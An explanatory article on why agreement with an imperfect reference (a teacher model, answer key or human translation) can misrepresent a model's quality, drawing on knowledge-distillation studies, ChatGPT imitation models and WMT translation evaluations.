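# Similarity to a reference model versus quality: measuring how good a model is when the reference is imperfect

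## What a score against a reference measures

Researchers and companies often score an AI model by comparing its output with a reference, which may be another model's output, a human expert's work or an answer key. These scores are cheap to produce and easy to repeat, and they track quality well enough while the reference is clearly better than the model. But if the reference contains mistakes and the model becomes good enough to avoid some of them, those correct answers lower its score because they differ from the reference.

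A school test illustrates scoring against an imperfect reference. A geography teacher wrongly believes that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and tells her class so. One student copies this into his notes, while another has read otherwise and doesn't believe it. The teacher writes "visible" in the answer key, which an assistant uses to mark the test, so the student who copied her claim gets the mark and the one who doubted it loses it. The essay question has no key, so a colleague acts as judge by reading two essays side by side and picking the better one. If he also believes the wall is visible, the mistaken essay may well win. The ground truth is whether people can actually see the wall from the Moon, which neither the assistant nor the colleague checked.

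The words mean almost the same thing in machine learning. A teacher is a model or person whose outputs developers use to train a model, called the student. A judge can be a person or another model.

### Four uses of a reference

A reference can be used to score a model by how often, or how closely, the model's output matches the reference's. This score is called agreement, or fidelity. Marking a test with an answer key works the same way. No model can score higher than one that copies the reference exactly, including its mistakes.

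The reference can also serve as a baseline. Developers compare every other model's answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor, and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the other model's answer. A model can score higher than the reference on this measure, but a poor model can also get a high win rate if the anchor is slightly worse.

The reference can also be the judge that decides which output counts as better. In that role, the errors it fails to notice matter more than the answers it would give itself. Finally, it can be the training target, when developers train a student model to reproduce its outputs (distillation). The reference scores nothing here, and this use causes little trouble unless the same reference is later used for evaluation. One strong chatbot can easily serve in several of these roles at once.

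*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates reference-based metrics from reference-free ones. It also distinguishes the annotator, who labels a test set beforehand, from the evaluator, who assesses outputs afterwards. An annotator's mistake puts a wrong answer in the key, which penalizes every model that answers correctly, while an evaluator's mistake can depend on what each model wrote.

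### Positive and negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an Amazon paper on updating image classifiers, splits the differences between a new model and its reference into two kinds. A positive flip is an item that the reference gets wrong and the new model gets right. A negative flip is the reverse. The reference in the paper was the previous version of a classifier, but the definitions work just as well for a teacher and a student.

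Every question on a test falls into one of four groups: both right, both wrong, positive flip, negative flip. Writing each as a share of all questions,

teacher's accuracy = both right + negative flips

student's accuracy = both right + positive flips

and subtracting the first line from the second leaves

**student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = positive flips − negative flips.**

Agreement depends on the same two quantities, but adds them together:

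agreement = 1 − positive flips − negative flips − different errors

where "different errors" are questions on which both are wrong and give different wrong answers (on a yes/no test there are none). So quality turns on the difference between the two kinds of flip, while in an agreement score both count as the same disagreement.

Suppose a teacher is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and students A and B each agree with it on 900. On the other 100, A is wrong where the teacher is right (negative flips), and B is right where the teacher is wrong (positive flips). The table also includes a student that answers every question correctly.

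| Student | Both right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Both wrong, same answer | Accuracy | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 70% | 90% |
| B | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

Students A and B differ by twenty points in accuracy but have the same agreement score. When the teacher's answers are the key, the perfect student ranks last, though it should rank first. If we know only that the teacher is 80% accurate and that a student agrees with it 90% of the time, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. To find the difference between the student's accuracy and the teacher's, we need to check only the 100 disputed questions against ground truth, because the two score the same on the other 900. But ground truth may well be hardest to get for the disputed questions.

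Flips are common in real models, even when overall accuracy barely changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on the ImageNet photo collection, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. With those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of the images.

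Language models show the same pattern. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by more than run-to-run noise would explain. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the model got reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. The Qwen losses are less certain, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many. For the Llama pair, a single run per question flagged 329 changes, a quarter of which were noise, and missed 42% of the real changes.

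The size of a disagreement with a reference gives some information about whether the new answer is worse, but often very little. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested roughly this on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking whether the distance an update moves a model on a given question predicts that its answer got worse. In one of their examples, a woman teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with fifteen students per class who pay $15 each. The old model correctly calculated her weekly earnings as $7,425. The new model, though more accurate overall, answered $2,925, which is the total if only one weekday is counted. One of their distance measures compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the new model's answer. Across four maths and coding benchmarks and five updates,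 it ranked a negative flip, where a right answer becomes wrong as in this example, above a randomly chosen other item with probability between 0.51 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. They also tried sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. This reversed negative flips but also positive ones, and only one of the three cases they discuss ended with a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

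Published flip rates need checking, because papers divide by different totals and at least one miscounts the flips. Yan and colleagues count negative flips as a share of all items, so student A's rate is 10%. Sheng and Lu count them as a share of the items the old model got right, which makes the same student's rate 12.5%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with quantized copies, which store the model's weights in fewer bits. It correctly proves, with the same four groups, that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal answers, but it miscounts flips. Its highest score for "both right" is 68.2%, and it counts the remaining 31.8% as decisions that flipped. Based on the accuracies it reports for that model (80.8% before quantization, 71.0% after), 12.6% of the answers are negative flips and 2.8% are positive flips. Both versions got the other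 16.4% wrong.

### How much two models can agree

The accuracies of two models limit how often their answers can agree, whether or not one model learned from the other. If the accuracies are a and b, exactly one model is right on at least |a − b| of the questions. Their answers differ on those questions, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. At least one model is wrong on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the questions, so both are right on at least a + b − 1 of them when that number is positive. If each question has a single correct answer, the models agree whenever both are right, so agreement is at least a + b − 1.

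Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give the same upper limit in *Beyond accuracy*. Their lower limit, |a + b − 1|, can be higher because they record only whether each answer was right or wrong, so any two wrong answers count as a match.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), a study of how faithfully image classifiers copy their teachers, uses three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95% to illustrate how accuracy limits agreement. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on 50% to 60% of questions, and the 75% model can agree with it on 70% to 80%. The range between the 55% and 75% models is much wider, from 30% to 80%. The 75% model is therefore certain to agree with the 95% model more often than the 55% model does, though none of the three learned from another. High accuracy alone produces a lot of agreement. *More Accurate,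 Less Human* (2026), a paper on machine vision, calculates that two observers who are each 95% accurate and err independently are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items.

The same limits mean that agreement scores penalize a student that is more accurate than its teacher. If a teacher is 80% accurate, a perfect student must agree with it on exactly 80% of questions. If a student agrees with its teacher on a share g of questions, its accuracy can exceed the teacher's by at most 1 − g. As Stanton and colleagues point out, a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it.

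The standard correction for chance agreement does not help here. Geirhos and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where the expected agreement between two independent models with accuracies a and b is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Student A has an expected agreement of 0.62 and a kappa of about 0.74, while student B has an expected agreement of 0.74 and a kappa of about 0.62. After the correction, the worse student looks more like the teacher than the better one does. Kappa was originally a measure of agreement between human raters, and Geirhos and colleagues repurposed it to detect whether two systems make errors on the same items. Student A reproduces every one of the teacher's errors, so its higher kappa is not a fault in the measure.

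### What counts as a gain over a teacher

If agreement can't show that a student has become better, we need another measure. A gain over a teacher is legitimate if the student improves on a named axis and any losses on other axes are reported. An axis is one separately measured aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, honesty or playing strength. The improvement must be shown by a measure of absolute quality, meaning how well an output meets a stated standard that doesn't depend on the teacher's output. The measure also can't be the quantity the student trained on.

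The arithmetic above is why the teacher's output should not be part of the standard. The student's answers can still be compared with the teacher's. If an independent judge with stated criteria prefers the student's answers, that can be evidence that the student is better on those criteria, though it doesn't show how good either model is.

The ban on evaluating a student with the quantity it was trained to optimize comes from Goodhart's law, which Carro and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A student trained to score well with a particular judge will probably do so, but finding out whether its answers improved takes a separate measurement.

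The definition should include losses because averages hide them. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics but got worse at law. A law firm that upgraded Qwen because of its overall score would have ended up with a model that was worse at legal work. Small overall gains call for the most care, because *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of language-model updates, found more negative flips where the overall improvement was smaller.

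Student B, which scored 90%, passes only if the ground truth for the 1,000 questions comes from somewhere other than the teacher, B did not train on those questions, and someone has looked at what else changed.

### When matching the reference is the goal

Sometimes agreement with the reference is the goal. Someone who compresses a model to fit on a phone usually wants the smaller model to behave like the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models with accuracy similar to the original's still changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. It proposed measuring the distance from the original by the percentage of these flips and by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Stanton and colleagues point out that a developer using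 distillation may want a small model to keep a large model's robustness or well-calibrated uncertainty, which requires the small model to match the large one closely.

Customers who rent a model over the internet have a similar interest. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of such services, runs a fixed set of 1,024 prompts through each provider's copy and computes its KL divergence from the original developer's own service. It flags copies that diverge too far as "quantized or modified", but doesn't penalize providers who disclose the compression. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for the same kind of check, acknowledges that a deviation may occasionally improve task results. It still counts as a deviation because the customer paid for, and perhaps tested, a particular model.

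Software updates fall in between. A photo application that mislabels pictures it used to get right annoys its users even if its average accuracy has improved, and Yan and colleagues note that these new errors, called negative flips, can also break programs that use the labels. Copying the old model would remove every negative flip but would also prevent any improvement. Yan and colleagues instead train the new model to imitate the old one much more strongly on images that the old one classified correctly. When they retrained one ImageNet classifier this way, negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate hardly changed (30.29% without the method, 30.47% with it). The method needs labels to identify where the old model was right, because agreement between the models doesn't provide that information.

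## Students that copy a teacher: image classifiers and chatbots

Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually so that a small, cheap model can replace a large one. Agreement with the teacher is not always a reliable guide to the student's quality. Researchers have found settings where the student that matches its teacher most closely is also the best model, and others where a closer match is worse.

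### How distillation works

An image classifier gives every category a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives a photo of a cat logits of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The conversion, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives 87.9% for cat, 11.9% for dog and 0.2% for lorry. Ordinary training uses only the correct category, called a hard label. Distillation uses all of the teacher's probabilities, called a soft label, which also shows that this cat looks more like a dog than a lorry.

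Well-trained teachers often assign almost all the probability to one category, leaving the others close to zero. Developers therefore divide the logits by a number called the temperature (τ) before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 4, the three categories for the same photo get 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%, so the less likely ones have more influence on the student.

The student processes the same photo and produces its own probabilities. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

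**loss = α × L(true label) + (1 − α) × τ² × L(teacher)**

L(true label) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct category. L(teacher) is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for a category at temperature τ, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all categories. For a given teacher, L(teacher) is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures, and α sets how much the true labels count. With α = 0, the student learns from the teacher alone. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues with introducing this method for image classifiers in 2015.

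Researchers measure how closely a student matches its teacher in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test items on which both give their highest probability to the same answer. Average KL divergence compares the probabilities they give to every answer. It averages Σ p log(p/q) over the test items, where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, a student that gives them 60% and 40% still counts as agreeing, though the KL divergence is 0.23.

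### A student that beats its identical teacher

Stanton and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2021 with α = 0 to make the students as faithful as possible. In the easiest experiment, they trained a small network, LeNet-5, on only 200 handwritten digits, and it classified 84% to 86% of new digits correctly. They then trained an identical network on this teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 images from a larger handwriting collection. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits and was no more accurate. An identical network trained on the true labels for the same 60,000 digits would have been over 99% accurate, about 14 points better than the student.

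Photographs gave a different result. The teacher was now a ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, and the task was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. The student was again an identical network, and its training data included up to 50,000 synthetic images from an image generator. With more synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher more often on test photos, though always on less than 80% of them, and its accuracy fell. The student trained on the smallest set was more accurate than its teacher, so copying the teacher more closely lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's.

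A perfect copy can't beat its teacher, so the student's gain came from the photos on which the two differed. These were more than a fifth of the test photos, and the student was right more often than the teacher on them. Stanton and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that matching the teacher imprecisely keeps the student from fitting its training data too closely.

The choice of images probably matters too. A ResNet-56 classifies nearly all of its own training photos correctly, so its outputs for them are close to the true labels, with some added information about which categories look alike. Those outputs include few of the mistakes it makes on new photos, so the student has few to copy. The result of another 2021 experiment fits this explanation. The researchers trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, then trained one student on the teacher's outputs for that half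 and another on its outputs for the unseen half. The first student was less faithful to the teacher but more accurate.

Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that distilling a network into another with the same architecture could produce a better network, and called the results born-again networks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language models in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled programs from a model and fine-tuned the same model on them, without checking whether the programs worked. Six models from three families improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. But *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training a model on its own raw outputs can also make it worse. It got better results across several subjects by having the model check its outputs and discard the ones that failed.

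A model's generalization gap is the difference between its performance on its training data and on new data. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if the teacher's gap is large, a student can have a much smaller one only by diverging further from the teacher.

### When the teacher is much better

Stanton and colleagues then replaced the single teacher with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of three separately trained ResNet-56 networks. As they added synthetic images, agreement rose again, and this time the student's accuracy also rose slightly. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members, so when a single student network disagrees with it, the student is more likely to be wrong.

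The same pattern appeared on IMDB film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative, and on the larger ImageNet photo collection. In each row below, the student is a single network of the same type as the networks that make up the teacher.

| Test | Networks in teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
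| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Because the film reviews have only two possible labels, the accuracies and agreement determine the flips. The student of a single network corrected its teacher on 7.3% of reviews and introduced new errors on 6.3%. With five networks as the teacher, the student corrected 4.1% and introduced errors on 5.1%. The better teacher left fewer mistakes to correct, so the student was wrong in more than half of the remaining disagreements. Agreement is still only a rough guide to accuracy. Going from three teacher networks to five raised agreement by 1.0 point on IMDB and 0.6 points on ImageNet, while the student's accuracy rose by 0.1 points or less.

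To estimate how much of this agreement came from accuracy alone, Stanton and colleagues trained a control student in the same way from an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. They did this for five-network ensembles on CIFAR-100, where the most faithful student agreed with its teacher on 86% of test photos. The control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the students trained to copy it did. Without such a control, a high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that a student learned anything specific to its teacher.

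Fidelity was low even when the student had enough capacity to match its teacher. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights, but training didn't find those weights. In a test with smaller ResNet-20 networks, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% only when the researchers set its initial weights three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's; a quarter of the way was not enough.

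Stanton and colleagues still want more faithful students. Their main reason is accuracy. In the table's ensemble rows, the student is about a point worse than its teacher, and copying the teacher more closely is the obvious remedy. They also found that among students of ensembles, the most faithful one was always the best calibrated, meaning its probabilities best matched how often it was right, even when another student was more accurate. A third reason is that researchers sometimes distill a large model into a simpler one to interpret it, for example to learn how it makes medical diagnoses, and a poor copy could mislead them. Finally, they want to measure fidelity separately so that nobody mistakes an improvement in the student for knowledge received from the teacher.

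### ChatGPT's style without its facts

The opposite failure appeared in chatbots in 2023, when students came to resemble their teacher without getting better at the task. Several groups had fine-tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were almost as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested these claims by training their own imitation models. They started with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). Their main training set combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens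 (words or pieces of words).

About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model raised them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, however, training on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers did not improve on the original models, and sometimes lowered their scores. The researchers also built a narrow training set by having ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on the Natural Questions benchmark. The table gives scores on that benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

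| Base model | No ChatGPT data | Broad ChatGPT data | 6,000 factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The drops in the middle column may overstate how much knowledge the models lost. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a stored answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full conversational sentences can lose points for a correct fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of the benchmarks. The results are stronger evidence that factual accuracy did not improve than that it fell.

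The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list in 83% of these cases, so the trained model was nearly as consistent with ChatGPT's use of lists as ChatGPT was itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One prompt asked how actor-critic methods in machine learning improve on an older method, REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong.

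A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily miss this. The researchers had removed programming prompts from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably. The raters were therefore rewarding resemblance to a familiar kind of good answer, so their ratings worked as a reference-based score even though nobody computed any agreement. Copying ChatGPT's style still helped in one way. The imitation models also learned to decline questionable requests and produced less toxic text as a result, but this didn't make their answers more accurate.

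Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should build better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones, but developers continued to use imitation. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes distillation as a dominant, cheap way to give small models specialized abilities, and says developers routinely fine-tune them on step-by-step reasoning from the strongest models. This practice fits the right-hand column of the table better than the middle one. The 2023 results are evidence that copying a chatbot's general conversation does not transfer its knowledge, but they also showed that copying its answers on one narrow task could work.

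### Agreement in newer language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) made the largest recent comparison of fidelity and quality in small language models, reported in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested them on 19 sets of tasks in mathematics, common sense and following instructions. Distillation generally beat ordinary fine-tuning, and the smallest students gained the most. In mathematics, it improved the smallest Qwen student by 10.4% and the 7-billion-parameter one by only 0.2%.

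Higher agreement with the teacher did not predict better student performance. Ramesh and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Across six mathematics tests, the correlation between student performance and top-1 agreement ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, meaning that students that agreed more tended to do worse, but it was statistically significant on only two of the tests. None of the eight common-sense tests showed a significant correlation. The overlap in wording between the student's reasoning and the teacher's also had no significant correlation with performance.

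These correlations don't show that disagreeing with the teacher makes a student better, because the student's size could affect both its fidelity to the teacher and its performance. The paper seems to use "student performance" to mean the improvement from distillation, since it reports a correlation of −0.66 between performance and model size in mathematics and describes this as larger students gaining less. To isolate the effect of closer copying, researchers would have to vary fidelity while keeping the student and the teacher the same.

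The noisy-teacher test is closer to a controlled experiment. Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's logits before distillation and increased the noise in steps. With a standard deviation of 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter student of a 3-billion-parameter teacher lost 3.6% in mathematics. With a standard deviation of 5, accuracy collapsed, and a 0.5-billion-parameter student of the same teacher fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. A language model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and Qwen's has around 150,000 tokens, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises the logits of some irrelevant tokens by more than 20. These results show that the student needs the information in the teacher's outputs, not just any soft labels, even though closer agreement with the teacher doesn't reliably bring higher accuracy.

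Disagreement with the teacher also doesn't show where a student has gone wrong. *DiffGate* (2026) measured how far an 8-billion-parameter teacher diverged from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student at each token of the student's solutions. On mathematics problems, the average disagreement was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions. The largest differences often fell on ordinary words or names unrelated to the error.

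Some of the teacher's behaviour is not worth copying. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students performed better on new text and memorized less of their training data than models that had received ordinary fine-tuning. The students did not memorize most of the examples that the teacher had memorized and the fine-tuned models had not. An agreement score that included those examples would penalize the students for not memorizing them.

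Copying a teacher's reasoning faithfully may matter less than it seems. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on problems together with the intermediate steps of a formal solver, a program that follows exact rules. It trained other models on corrupted steps that had no connection to the problem. These models performed about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This shows that a student can learn to give correct answers without reproducing valid reasoning, but the result may not apply to large chatbots, because the experiment used formal problems and models trained only on them.

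### When fidelity predicts quality

If a change in training removes positive and negative flips at the same rate, the student's accuracy moves towards the teacher's, so it rises if the teacher was more accurate and falls if the student was. The larger the teacher's lead, the larger the share of disagreements that are the student's mistakes, and the more useful fidelity is as a sign of quality.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled six teachers into five small students to tell whether a spray of particles in a collider came from a top quark. The students also learned from the true labels, with 70% of the weight on the teacher. Every student improved with every teacher, and stronger teachers nearly always helped more. When the models were set to keep half of the real top-quark sprays, the number of background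 sprays (those from other sources) rejected for each one let through rose by an average of 9% with the weakest teacher and 40% with the strongest.

All five students of the weakest teacher ranked top quarks above background more accurately overall than the teacher did, and two of them had already done so before distillation. None of the students matched the accuracy of either of the two strongest teachers. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the students copied mistakes that only their own teacher made. A strong teacher still helped because it made fewer such mistakes.

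Ramesh and colleagues had found almost no overall correlation between a teacher's performance and how much its students gained. Their teachers and students varied in more ways, and some students learned less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one. For example, the best teacher for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student had 7 billion parameters, not 14 billion. They also found that a teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned on the task could reduce the student's performance by up to 40%. A larger and generally more capable model can therefore still be a poor reference for a specific task.

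Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, derive a formula that separates what better copying can fix from what it can't. They consider linear regression, in which a student fits a straight-line relationship to a teacher's noisy answers. On average,

**student's squared error = teacher's systematic error + error from noise in the teacher's answers + noise in the test data**

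Averaging k of the teacher's answers to each question divides the middle term by k, which makes the student both more faithful and more accurate. The first term doesn't depend on k. Fidelity therefore helps while noise is a large part of the error, but after that the student still has the teacher's mistakes. In this simple model, a student can't be expected to beat a teacher whose answers contain no noise.

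Cui and Pei also tested the idea on language models, with GPT-2 as the teacher and a smaller version as the student. Students trained on one sampled answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. Training on five answers instead of one raised the similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353, where 1 means identical. A correct answer in different words could still score below 1.

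The teacher must also be better at the skill being measured, and the training data must give the student a chance to copy that skill. ChatGPT knew far more facts than LLaMA, yet students trained on its general conversation mostly picked up its tone and layout, while training on 6,000 factual questions transferred some of its factual accuracy. The same student can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of distillation during a language model's initial training, one teacher made its student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better at predicting text from other sources.

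A student can also keep its teacher's score but lose something the score doesn't measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects examples involving calibration, privacy, robustness and the ability to decline a question. In one, a method called MetaCompress tested distilled models of computer code by rewriting programs without changing their behaviour. Student and teacher behaved differently in up to 62% of cases that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Wang proposes that developers name the abilities that matter for a model's intended use, test whether the student has kept them, and publish any losses they decide to accept. He adds that some of a teacher's behaviour should not be preserved, so whoever lists these abilities must decide what good performance is without simply copying the teacher's.

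## Machine translation when the human reference is no longer the best translation

In machine translation, the reference is usually a human translation of the test text. A program called a metric compares each system's output with the reference, and researchers use the scores to rank systems and decide what to improve. This worked well enough while machines translated much worse than people. But in recent competitions at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), people who checked the translations against the original text often rated the best systems above the human reference.

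### How metrics compare a translation with a reference

The oldest metrics count matching pieces of text. BLEU, from 2002, counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes translations shorter than the reference. chrF counts short sequences of characters instead, so it gives some credit when only a word's ending differs.

The German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt um halb acht" means that the meeting starts at 7:30, but a careless translator could read "halb acht", literally "half eight", as 8:30. The table gives scores for three translations using a simplified BLEU, which is the square root of (share of matching words × share of matching word pairs), reduced if the translation is short. Against the correct reference, the mistaken translation matches 6 of 7 words and 5 of 6 word pairs, so it scores √(6/7 × 5/6) = 0.85.

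| Translation | Correct? | Reference: "The meeting starts at half past seven" | Reference: "The meeting starts at half past eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting starts at half past seven | Yes | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The meeting starts at half past eight | No | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| The meeting begins at 7:30 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The third translation is correct but scores lowest with either reference, because a reference is only one of many good translations of a sentence. If the reference contains the mistake, the wrong translation gets a perfect score.

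BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the translation's embeddings are to the reference's. "7:30" and "half past seven" can count as similar, but so can "seven" and "eight". In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of text metrics, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn that even sentences with opposite meanings may have similar embeddings.

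The newest metrics, such as XCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They take the source sentence, the translation and the reference as input, and predict the translation's quality. In principle, such a metric could use the source to detect errors in the reference.

### Marking errors against the source

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), human annotators read the source text next to a translation and mark each error with its type and severity. In the version WMT uses, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage that isn't really a translation adds 25. The score is the average number of points per segment (a sentence or paragraph), so lower is better.

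Suppose a human reference has four segments. One gives the time of the meeting as 8:30, a major error. Another has a clumsy phrase and a missing comma, and the other two are flawless. Its score is

(5 + 1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.525.

A system that makes three minor errors in the same four segments scores 3 / 4 = 0.75. It makes as many errors as the human translator, but none as serious, so it ranks higher. A metric such as BLEU can't rank a system above the reference, because the reference matches itself perfectly. MQM scores translations against a list of weighted error types, so it measures absolute quality, much as a rubric does for medical advice.

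Human raters can share the metrics' bias if they judge translations against the reference instead of the source. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tended to favour literal machine translations and to rank human translations lower when they differed from the reference.

### Where the human reference ranks

WMT's annotators mark the human reference in the same way they mark the competing systems' translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected their annotations for 2022 to 2024. Two of the English–German tests had two references each, labelled A and B.

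| Year and languages | Reference's MQM score | Best system's MQM score | Reference's rank | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German (A) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1 of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 English–German (B) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 3 of 16 | 36% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1.42 | 1.57 | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 English–German | 3.09 | 3.81 | 1 of 13 | 59% |
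| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 4.86 | 2.10 | 12 of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 English–German (A) | 2.23 | 1.69 | 9 of 19 | 48% |
| 2024 English–German (B) | 1.96 | 1.69 | 6 of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 0.55 | 0.12 | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 1.38 | 1.25 | 2 of 15 | 32% |

A human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Only English–German appears in all three years, so the choice of languages could explain part of the change. Most references contained errors even when they were the best translation available. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments and still beat every system. Strict marking probably explains some of the highest percentages, because the two pairs with the highest percentages also had the most errors marked in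 their machine translations.

These ranks are based on average scores, with no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. The Japanese–Chinese reference trailed the best system by 0.13 points, or about one minor error in every eight segments. In all but one of these tests, a single annotator marked each segment, and another annotator might have found different errors or called a minor one major. The error weights are also a convention, and some systems could change places if a major error counted for 3 points instead of 5.

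MQM scores are not comparable between years either, because the annotators, guidelines and texts change. The better English–German reference in 2022 scored 0.64 and the only one in 2023 scored 3.09 (lower is better), but both ranked first in their year.

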